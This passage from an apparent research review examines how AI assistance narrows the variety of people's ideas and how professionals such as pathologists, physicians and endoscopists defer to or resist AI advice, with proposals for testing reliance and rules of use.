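Many researchers instead measure how similar two answers are with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, show how this can mislead. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed. Two AI-written ideas, for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 because both mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. If an assistant polishes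 everyone's prose, their ideas may look more alike than they are.

Deng and colleagues collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and each of 99 GPT-4o sessions, and labelled every idea by its area of fitness, the need it met and the form of the product. Within a list, people and GPT-4o added new labels at the same rate, about one per idea. But ten people together covered 26 of the 28 possible labels, while ten GPT-4o sessions covered 19. Someone who reads one list from an assistant therefore cannot tell that colleagues are getting much the same list. The gap may also be growing. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered about 14 labels, compared with about 9 for GPT-4o and about 4 for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

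Comparing lists in pairs also complicates the statistics, because the pairs aren't independent. Twenty people form 190 pairs, and one unusual person affects nineteen of them. Researchers can account for this by randomly shuffling the "AI user" labels among the participants many times and counting how often the gap between groups is at least as large as the real one.

### Two design experiments with opposite results

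Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave 60 students with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone first saw an example, a robot with 14 features that raters later looked for in the students' sketches. Twenty students had no help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney V4, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions.

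The published estimates imply that a typical sketch shared about 3.3 of the 14 features with the example when students had no help, 4.6 when they had image search and 4.9 when they had AI. The evidence that both tools increased copying is strong, but the difference between the tools could easily be due to chance. Some features, such as arms and legs, would appear in many characters anyway, and because every student saw the example, the experiment can't show how many of the 14 they would have drawn without it.

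According to the paper's summary, AI users also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They averaged 4.6 sketches each, compared with about 5.5 for students without help and 3.8 for those with image search. The plausible ranges for AI's effect on the number and variety of sketches both include zero, and originality fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI users also spent part of their 20 minutes at the computer, and after allowing for that, the researchers found no sign that they sketched more slowly than students without help.

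The students often steered the AI towards the example themselves. Of their 117 requests, 57% contained the word "robot", "chatbot" or a misspelling of it, and 44% of the resulting pictures showed humanoid robots. When the AI's pictures shared more features with the example, the student's next sketch tended to share more with it too (a correlation of 0.56).

The design fixation score can also miss fixation. One student asked the AI for a "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled its pictures. These sketches scored low because they looked nothing like the example robot. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. To catch it, an evaluator has to count features copied from the assistant's answers as well as from the original example.

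*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (Hou et al., 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the search for ideas. In the first study, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county. In the second, 120 professional designers made an advertisement for a farm product. Both tasks had an idea stage and an execution stage, in which people turned their preferred idea into a finished design. The researchers randomly assigned people to use an AI image generator in the idea stage, the execution stage, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work from 1 to 7.

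| Effect of AI | Students of other subjects | Design students | Professional designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea stage: gain in novelty | 1.0 to 1.3 points | 0.7 to 1.3 points | 2.6 to 2.7 points |
| Idea stage: ideas tried without AI, then with it | 1.6, 2.3 | 1.9, 2.9 | 1.9, 3.7 |
| Execution stage: extra gain in novelty | 0.6 points | 0.2 points (could be chance) | 0.6 points (could be chance) |
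| Execution stage: extra time | 1 minute (could be chance) | 13 minutes | 15 minutes |

The idea-stage ranges cover both the group that had AI only in that stage and the group that had it throughout. The execution-stage figures are for the group that had AI only in the execution stage.

Hou and colleagues attribute the slower execution to expertise fixation, their term for a mental set that comes from long practice. On their account, trained designers have a settled way of finishing a design, and the AI's output doesn't fit it. Consistent with this, professionals who had AI only during execution made more revisions than those without it (16.3 versus 13.0). But they might also have revised more because the AI's pictures were hard to edit, or because trained designers notice more to correct. Hou and colleagues also didn't identify a better method that the designers had overlooked, so a mental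 set is only one possible explanation.

### Why the results differ

Expertise doesn't explain the disagreement about the idea stage, because novices, design students and professionals all gained at that stage. Better technology probably doesn't explain it either, since the students in Hou and colleagues' study gained with an early image generator, Stable Diffusion V1.1.

Time probably explains part of it. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues stopped everyone after 20 minutes, while Hou and colleagues let participants with AI take longer, and they did. The published figures imply that students spent about 6.5 minutes on the idea stage without AI and 12 minutes with it. With AI, they tried about 50% more ideas but took over 80% more time, so AI didn't help them try ideas faster.

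The form of the work also matters. In the chatbot experiment, everyone drew by hand, so AI users' sketches looked no more finished than anyone else's. In the poster experiments, people could include AI pictures in their designs, and raters may have given a polished picture more credit for novelty than a rough sketch of an equally new idea.

Most importantly, the two teams measured different things. Hou and colleagues inferred lower fixation from higher novelty ratings and more ideas tried. They did not count features copied from the AI's pictures or compare one designer's poster with another's. A designer could try four ideas instead of two and still choose a striking picture and copy it closely. Everyone else in the group could do the same, so both findings might be true of the same people. Scoring the existing posters for copied features and for similarity to other designers' posters would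 be an easy way to check.

### What reviews of many experiments found

Two reviews support the distinction between individuals and groups. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced more creative work than people without it (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were much less diverse (by 0.86 standard deviations). The diversity result comes from only six comparisons in four studies, with 1,017 participants. At least two of those studies measured similarity with software, so shared wording may have inflated the difference.

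De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) used more data, 61 results from 19 studies, and also found that AI made people's work more alike, though the effect was small. The later conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), estimates the effect at 0.33 standard deviations and reports that publication bias does not explain it. This is the better estimate of the average effect, but it comes from creative tasks and may not apply to managers listing options for a decision.

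An experiment by Doshi and Hauser shows how such an effect can arise. People wrote eight-sentence stories, either alone or after seeing up to five short story ideas from an AI. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that AI improved the individual stories but made them less varied as a group.

The loss of variety might not be permanent. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) predicts that people will eventually combine standardised AI answers from different fields into new ideas, provided they treat those answers as raw material and don't simply defer to them. The argument is theoretical, with no new data, and gives no reason to expect variety to recover under uncontrolled use.

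### Is it AI, or any shared source?

People who all read the same guidebook might also list the same options. Oppenheimer and Patterson's experiment is useful because they collected their data before Google added AI answers to its search results. They gave students three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield, with or without Google, and analysed responses from 244 students. A search for uses of an umbrella led to a page with ten suggestions, while a search for uses of a shield gave only two: blocking attacks and hitting people.

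| Object | Uses per person without Google | Uses per person with Google | Different uses when the researchers pooled people's lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 7.8 | 9.7 | More with Google in groups of up to eight, fewer in larger groups |
| Shield | 6.5 | 5.9 (could be chance) | Fewer with Google in groups of every size |

The umbrella result has the same pattern as the council officers' lists. Google helped each person, but 21 of the 68 people who had it began with one of the same two sequences of three uses. The researchers simulated groups by repeatedly drawing people at random and counting the different uses on their combined lists. This is a good way to measure overlap, but the 10,000 groups aren't independent evidence because they were all drawn from the same few dozen people.

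The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Oliva and Storm, in which 297 people listed up to five uses for a brick, a nail, a paper clip and a safety pin. Five raters each sorted the answers for each object into kinds of use. In all 20 comparisons, larger groups had more kinds of use without Google than with it. The comparisons reuse the same people's answers, so they are not independent, but they show that the result doesn't depend on one rater's way of sorting.

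The results for quality were less consistent. When raters scored the umbrella and shield uses for novelty, groups without Google did better in two comparisons, groups with Google did better in one, and five were ties. For the shield, people with Google tended to give rarer uses, even though their groups produced fewer different uses overall. Oppenheimer and Patterson suggest that people who expect help and don't get it may try harder to be creative, but they didn't test this.

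A shared source can therefore make people's options more alike without any AI. Memory research suggests that this happens because seeing some examples makes them easier to recall and blocks recall of others. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) propose that passive use of AI adds to this effect, because the model's ideas are typical to begin with and reading them then narrows what the person can recall. But popular web pages also tend to offer typical ideas, and in the chatbot experiment, image search increased copying almost as much as AI did.

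Most experiments compare AI with no help, so they can't show whether AI narrows people's options more than other sources do. The effect of AI could be larger if people consult it about everything, or smaller if each person's conversation goes differently. A fair test would have one group work alone, one use an assistant and one use another shared source, such as a handbook or a search engine without AI summaries.

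### Managers who proposed more control

*GenAI Tools and Decision-Making*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment that comes closer to ordinary decisions. MBA students imagined that they managed delivery drivers at Amazon. The drivers had been switching off an app that tracked their speeding, braking and phone use, because they found it invasive and sometimes unfair, but the company needed the data for safety reports. One group of students had to consult ChatGPT first, and the other had to rely on their own reflection and experience. Everyone then proposed three solutions in their own words.

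Students who had consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely as the other students to propose control-based solutions, such as punishing drivers, adding cameras, hiring auditors or asking drivers to report one another. The other students more often proposed listening to drivers, negotiating better conditions or reviewing workloads. Those who had used ChatGPT favoured control even when its answers also included more humane solutions. The researchers infer that using the technology, more than the content of its answers, put people in a controlling frame of mind.

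The instructions could also explain the result. Telling the comparison group to draw on their own experience may have reminded them of being employees and made them more sympathetic to the drivers. The students with ChatGPT may also have described the problem to it as drivers breaking a rule, and so fixed their attention on compliance before it replied. A third group that consulted a search engine or a written briefing, with otherwise identical instructions, would help separate these possibilities.

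Even if ChatGPT caused the difference, the result shows a shift in what people proposed, which is not the same as rigidity. A manager who suggests cameras, auditors and peer reporting has proposed three kinds of idea, though all of them involve monitoring. Ten managers who all suggest a listening session have proposed only one kind, even if it is kinder. To show narrowing, the researchers would have to sort the proposals into kinds and find fewer kinds in the ChatGPT group, either in each person's answer or across the group. To show a mental set, they could add an extinction problem, such as a second case in which monitoring had already failed and good drivers were resigning because of it.

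### When a narrower list leads to a worse decision

A narrower range of ideas does the most harm when people list their options first and then choose among them. Later work can improve a listed option, but, as Deng and colleagues point out, it can't add variety that was missing from the start.

The size of the loss depends on who decides. Suppose each kind of idea on the council officers' lists has a 10% chance of being excellent, independently of the others, and that the officers would recognise an excellent idea. If a list has n kinds of idea, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

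| Who decides | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 2 kinds, 19% | 4 kinds, 34% |
| Three officers who pool their lists | 6 kinds, 47% | 5 kinds, 41% |

The same assistant would clearly help an officer who decides alone and slightly hinder the committee. The committee might also benefit if the AI's suggestions were better than the officers' own. A longer list would do little for either if the officers couldn't tell good ideas from poor ones.

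Some decisions involve no search for options. A claims handler who must accept or refuse a claim needs to judge it well, so tests of reliance on AI are more informative than counts of ideas. Similar answers are not a problem when one option is known to be best, as when every nurse on a ward follows the same hygiene procedure.

When people do have to find options, an evaluator should record which ones they consider and which ones reach the decision. In a study by Hou and colleagues, professionals tried twice as many ideas with AI, but most took only one into execution, as they did without it. A committee that receives a single recommendation from each member doesn't benefit from the options they considered and dropped. If all the members used the same assistant, the committee may be choosing among several versions of one idea.

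## Checking professionals in their own work

Most of the experiments described so far tested students and online volunteers, usually on tasks where a mistake harmed nobody. Professionals know their field and may have used the same AI system for years, so a claim about them needs evidence from their own kind of work. An evaluator can give them simulated cases, plant errors in the AI's advice, temporarily switch the AI off, or study records of ordinary decisions. Live decisions provide the most realistic evidence, but the evaluator often doesn't know which of the AI's answers were right, and can't put a patient or customer at risk to find out.

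### Simulated cases

In a simulated case, professionals look at an image or read a description and decide what they would do. Everyone sees the same cases, the evaluator can establish the best answer beforehand, and mistakes don't affect patients.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this method with 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples). The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

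One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided judgements (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was correct switched to the wrong side, matching the AI's incorrect advice. In another 29, correct advice fixed an expert's mistake. Switching to the AI's side of the threshold therefore did slightly more harm than good, although the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

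The 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The share of right answers that experts gave up when the AI was wrong is therefore higher. It would be 38% if there were 100 cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, and 19% if there were 200.

When the researchers modelled the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Even when the AI was further from the truth than the expert had been, its estimate had a weight of 0.30. Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence that experts could not fully disregard poor advice. But no group judged the images twice without AI. Experts sometimes give a different answer when they look at an image again after two weeks, so some of the 38 switches might have happened without any advice.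 The weights have the same problem, because an expert who corrects an earlier mistake can move closer to the AI's estimate without being influenced by it.

Wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the images, the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure (0.48, against 0.41 without it). That may have been sensible, since their unaided estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry.

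Counting accepted and rejected advice would miss much of what happened in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six written cases each, based on real patients and chosen for their complexity. The physicians had to decide on fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for the next four hours. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

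The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one kind of AI advice and withheld it in one case per physician for comparison.

| Advice shown | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

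Physicians who saw a recommendation did better than those who were told which options to avoid, but no kind of advice was reliably better or worse than none. The AI's recommendations were often poor in these cases, although the same system had appeared to improve on doctors' decisions in an analysis of 6,928 past patients.

Physicians who saw an AI recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which looks like uncritical acceptance. But when the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of choices were one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different drug plan, compared with 25.5% without AI. These neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call choosing a neighbouring plan advice adaptation,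 and suggest that disagreeing with the AI prompted physicians to reconsider the case.

The gain may also have been partly luck, because there were just six cases and moving partway towards poor advice helps only if a better plan happens to be close to that advice. The increase from 25.5% to 38.8% could itself be due to chance, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. There is little direct evidence that disagreement made physicians think harder. Of the 158 who wrote comments, seven mentioned thinking harder or re-evaluating the patient, five of them in the recommendation group. One of them felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". In a checklist after each case, physicians in the recommendation group were also more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan.

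Simulated cases leave out much of real work. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have been less diligent than in routine diagnosis, and that a countdown is unlike the pressure of a heavy caseload. The sepsis physicians could not examine the patient, and the "optimal" treatments were the opinions of a panel that had to discuss 28 of its 88 ratings because its members disagreed widely. More realistic simulations can help. In *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, a review of how doctors' attention narrows in emergencies, Boitor, Surcel and colleagues (2026) note that simulations can reproduce the conditions that cause this narrowing. But these simulations take staff away from their patients, so few organisations could run enough of them to measure small effects.

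### Planted errors

A good AI system makes few errors, so evaluators often have to plant some. Each planted error should contradict something the professional can see. For example, a benefits office could put settled claims back into the queue with a changed AI recommendation, such as to pay a claim when a letter in the file rules out payment. Because the claims are already settled, no claimant would lose anything, whatever the staff decided.

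Planting errors in live cases is much harder to justify. Somebody would have to intercept every wrong decision before it took effect, and in a hospital even a short delay could hurt a patient. Staff should also know in advance that tests will take place in the coming months, and should see the results afterwards. The warning may make them more careful, so they will probably perform better than usual, but secret tests could destroy their trust in the employer and the system.

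Planting more errors makes the results more precise, but if there are too many, staff will notice that the AI has got worse and sensibly rely on it less. Suppose 20 people each meet five planted errors in cases they could judge correctly alone, and they keep the right answer in 25 of the 100 cases. The plausible range for the group's true rate is then about 18% to 34%, or wider if some people are much more careful than others. Five errors per person are far too few to judge any individual.

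Invented mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working model, which made real errors on images unlike those it was trained on. An office could reuse mistakes its own system has made.

### A test for office staff

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) presents a test that combines simulated cases with planted errors. It has 24 short scenarios about ordinary business decisions, such as choosing a supplier, planning stock or handling a complaint. Each scenario includes some evidence and an AI recommendation, and in half of the scenarios the recommendation is wrong. People make a first decision, judge the advice, make a final decision and rate their confidence. Eight scenarios focus on spotting errors in the advice, eight on combining it with other evidence, and eight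 on knowing when to accept or override it.

The researchers started with 30 scenarios, had ten experts review them, interviewed 20 employees about the wording and tried them on 120 more. They then gave the final version to 780 employees in Türkiye who worked in areas such as transport, purchasing and warehousing. Before the analysis, they had excluded 17 people for using outside AI help on the test.

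The answers were consistent enough to give a usable total score (an alpha of 0.88). People with higher scores did better on a reasoning test (a correlation of 0.46) and on a separate six-question test of business decisions (0.41). The score still helped to predict results on the business test after the researchers accounted for reasoning, memory, experience with AI and attitudes to it. Trust in AI was unrelated to the score (−0.01), so a questionnaire about trust could not have replaced the test.

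However, a low score does not indicate fixed acceptance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would get 12 of the 24 final decisions right, and the average was 11.4. Even when the advice was right, employees made the right final decision only 53% of the time, so many must have turned down good advice. They accepted wrong advice in about a third of the scenarios that contained it. To measure fixedness, an evaluator should therefore use the first decisions instead of the total score, and count how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice.

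Participants took the six-question test in the same session as the new one, so the correlation of 0.41 doesn't show that the new test predicts job performance. It is also unclear whether scores are stable, because nobody has taken the new test twice. Scores may not be comparable across occupations either, since some scenarios seem to have been relatively easier for planners and analysts than for operations staff. Mizrak and colleagues recommend the test for research and training, but advise against using it alone to hire, promote or discipline anyone.

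### Periods without AI

Switching the AI off shows how well people work alone, but not whether they will defer again when it is switched back on. The best-known study of this kind is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. For a trial, the system was active on only some dates.

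The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the AI system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the AI arrived | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
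| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not fall.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed that winter. The later patients were younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60. But they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients, and no centre carried on without AI as a comparison.

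If the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspects over-reliance was partly to blame, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for its marks.

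If the doctors were waiting for the AI's marks even on days without AI, that would be close to a mental set for consulting it. This explanation also seems more plausible than a loss of skill within three months, since the doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. They may also have tried less hard on days without AI. Eye tracking on those days would show whether they searched less widely than before.

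In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials with proper control conditions. There is already some evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign about long-term use.

A stronger design would introduce the AI first at a randomly chosen half of the centres and use the other half to measure seasonal and other changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall, researchers would need about 1,700 colonoscopies without AI in each group before the introduction and the same number after it. They would need more if endoscopists differed in how they reacted to the AI.

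Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit if using AI makes doctors worse at detecting adenomas without it. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI, and later in 30% with it and 22% without it. The AI appears to add eight percentage points, but the detection rate with AI is only two points higher than it was before the doctors had it.

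Withholding AI that works raises an ethical problem. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, so patients examined without it may be worse off. The researchers considered examinations without AI acceptable because examinations with and without it were both routine practice. They would be harder to defend once AI became the standard of care, and evaluators might then have to use recordings of past examinations instead.

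### Logs and direct observation

Many systems already record what they recommended and what the person did next. These logs cover real decisions and take little extra work to collect, but they rarely include what the person thought before seeing the advice, so researchers can't use them to tell deference from agreement. The sepsis study also showed that a person can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it.

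The time people spend on a case is also a poor guide to how carefully they checked it. A claims handler who accepts a recommendation in ten seconds may be careless, or may have seen a thousand similar claims. In Mizrak and colleagues' test, right answers took about 6% less time than wrong ones, after allowing for differences between people and scenarios. It is more useful to compare the time each person spends on different cases. If a handler accepts the AI's answer on files that contradict it, and spends no longer on them than on files that support it, she probably hasn't noticed the contradictions.

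Logs can easily become a means of surveillance. Staff who know that a manager is checking their times can leave a file open while they do something else, and records collected for research could later be used in a disciplinary case or lawsuit. An organisation should therefore decide beforehand who may see individual results and how they may use them.

Watching people work gives a better idea of their reasons. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, observed seven student and seven professional developers, who thought aloud for an hour while working on their own projects. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, and labelled any biases they saw. At least one label applied to 56.4% of the actions with a model and 43.7% of the others. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 56.4% as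 the share of all biased actions that involved a model. That share was 46.4%.)

The first of two relevant labels, "suggester preference", means favouring a suggestion because it comes from an automated source, without evidence that the source is better. It applied to 102 of the actions with a model, by ten developers. One developer who didn't want to write HTML, the language of web pages, pasted in a complete program from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until a version ran without errors seven minutes later.

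Seventy-six actions counted as "fixation", which means holding on to a first assumption despite contrary evidence. One developer pasted in ChatGPT's code for opening a file, got an error and blamed the software she was running it in. She tried the same code again and again before noticing that the file's location was wrong. She fixated on her own explanation of the error, so people using AI don't always fixate on the AI's answer.

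To see whether the biases did any harm, the researchers counted how often developers later undid or discarded an action. Developers reversed 43.4% of the fixation actions. But among all actions with a model, they reversed 30% of those labelled biased and 29% of the rest, so the actions labelled biased were in general no worse by this measure. They reversed only 22% of the actions that showed suggester preference. Taking suggestions on trust may have mostly worked, or developers may not have noticed the faults within the hour.

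The labels also depended on the judgement of researchers who could see in the recordings how each action turned out. Boitor and colleagues warn of the same problem when experts review medical records after something has gone wrong, because a choice that was reasonable at the time can look negligent in hindsight. It would be safer to stop each recording at the moment of decision and have the raters label it before they see the rest. Even then, the study could not show that language models cause bias, since developers may have turned to them for the harder parts of their work.

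### How to read a workplace result

If a manager finds that staff accepted 970 of an AI's last 1,000 recommendations, an evaluator can't tell from that rate alone whether the staff show cognitive fixedness. The evaluator needs to find the cases where the AI was wrong and see what staff did with them.

The evaluator should check a random sample of the accepted recommendations as well as the 30 rejections, and ask experienced people to judge the accepted cases again without seeing the AI's answer. The rejections include every error that staff caught but none that they missed, so checking only those would make staff look far more vigilant than they are.

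If 20 of the 30 rejections are justified, and reviewers find six errors in a sample of 194 accepted recommendations, a fifth of all those accepted, this suggests that staff missed about 30 errors overall. They therefore caught about 20 out of 50, or 40%. Because the sample contains only six errors, the true figure could plausibly be between about 24% and 59%. Reviewing more accepted recommendations would narrow this range, but calculating the acceptance rate from another thousand decisions would not.

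The reviewers should then check what the staff could have seen in each of the six cases. If five of the six files plainly contradicted the AI, fixed acceptance is a real possibility, although the staff could also have accepted the AI's answers because they had heavy workloads or didn't know its error rate. Repeating the review after a period of lighter workloads and quick feedback would help separate these explanations.

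## Rules of use that keep judgement flexible, and how to test them

If a review shows that staff miss errors they could have caught, the organisation can replace uncontrolled use of AI with rules. Some evidence supports checking outcomes. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about 42% of faulty advice when they had pay and feedback, compared with 20% without them. Researchers have also tried making people decide first, warning them about errors, and changing what the AI shows them, but each of these methods has drawbacks.

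### What a rule has to achieve

People who ignore the AI reject all of its wrong advice, so a higher rejection rate does not by itself show that a rule is useful. A useful rule has to make people reject more wrong advice without making them lose as many right answers by rejecting good advice. The gain also has to hold on new tasks, because otherwise people may only have learned to distrust the AI on the cases they practised.

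Suppose the manager of the claims handlers in the earlier example tries two rules. The first is a poster saying that the AI makes mistakes. The second requires handlers to read the letters in the file before they accept a recommendation. The results are invented.

| | No rule | Poster | Reading the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 34 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
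| Final answers right | 169 of 200 | 169 of 200 | 173 of 200 |

Under each rule, handlers keep five right answers that they used to give up when the advice was wrong. But the poster also leads them to reject right advice in five more cases, so it makes them more sceptical without making them more accurate. A manager who looked only at cases with wrong advice would miss this and think the two rules worked equally well.

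This can be hard to see in percentages. With the poster, relative self-reliance rises by 25 points and relative AI reliance falls by only 12.5, but the two changes cancel out because the AI was right twice as often as it was wrong in these disagreements. If a better AI were right in 60 disagreements and wrong in 10, the same changes would save 2.5 right answers and lose 7.5, so the poster would do harm.

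*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, recommends comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Alone, the handlers were right in 75% of cases and the AI in 85%. With the AI but no rule, the handlers reached 84.5%, which the review calls augmentation because they did better than they did alone. Under the second rule they reached 86.5%, which counts as synergy because it is better than either the handlers or the AI alone. Augmentation may be enough for an organisation that would never let the AI decide alone.

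Some groups need encouragement to rely on AI more, like the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight. In an interview published by MIT IDE about a study of chest X-rays, a researcher says people also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its prediction made people less accurate, so it might be better to hide uncertain predictions.

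### Deciding first, then seeing the AI's answer

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a quick judgement before it becomes a decision. These are called cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove on 75% of the questions.

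In two of the designs, workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The other three were forcing designs, in which workers had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Some workers also answered a set of questions without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
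| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than those who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the published averages imply that people were right on about 72% of the others when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with a forcing design. Per 100 questions, forcing seems to have added about five right answers when the AI was wrong and removed about four when it was right. This is a rough calculation, and the loss could be due to chance, but the result is very similar to the poster's.

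Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less, splitting them at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. The second increase could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who like to think. But the two groups improved about equally at choosing the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence for unequal benefits is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

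The people who enjoy thinking also liked the forcing designs less. They rated their wish to use the system at 3.44 out of 5 with these designs, compared with 3.75 when the suggestion appeared immediately, and they trusted it less. The other group's ratings did not reliably differ between designs. An organisation therefore can't judge such a rule by asking staff whether they like it.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two. Later work also suggests that committing to an answer first gives limited protection against following wrong advice. All the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered before they talked to the assistant, but without feedback they often followed it even when it was consistently wrong.

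Deciding first has a practical advantage over waiting or clicking a button because it leaves a record of the first answers, which an evaluator needs to calculate relative self-reliance. To limit the extra work, an office could require a first answer only in a random tenth of cases and in those where a mistake would be serious. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision.

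### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning would stop people from adopting an AI's systematic mistake. They reused their tissue-sample task, in which people first work with an AI that always gets one kind of sample wrong (10 of 60 cases in this study) and then work alone.

In Experiment 1, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In Experiment 2, half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group that read the warning but got no AI recommendations. The table shows participants' errors on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

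| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2, warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2, not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3, warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3, not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

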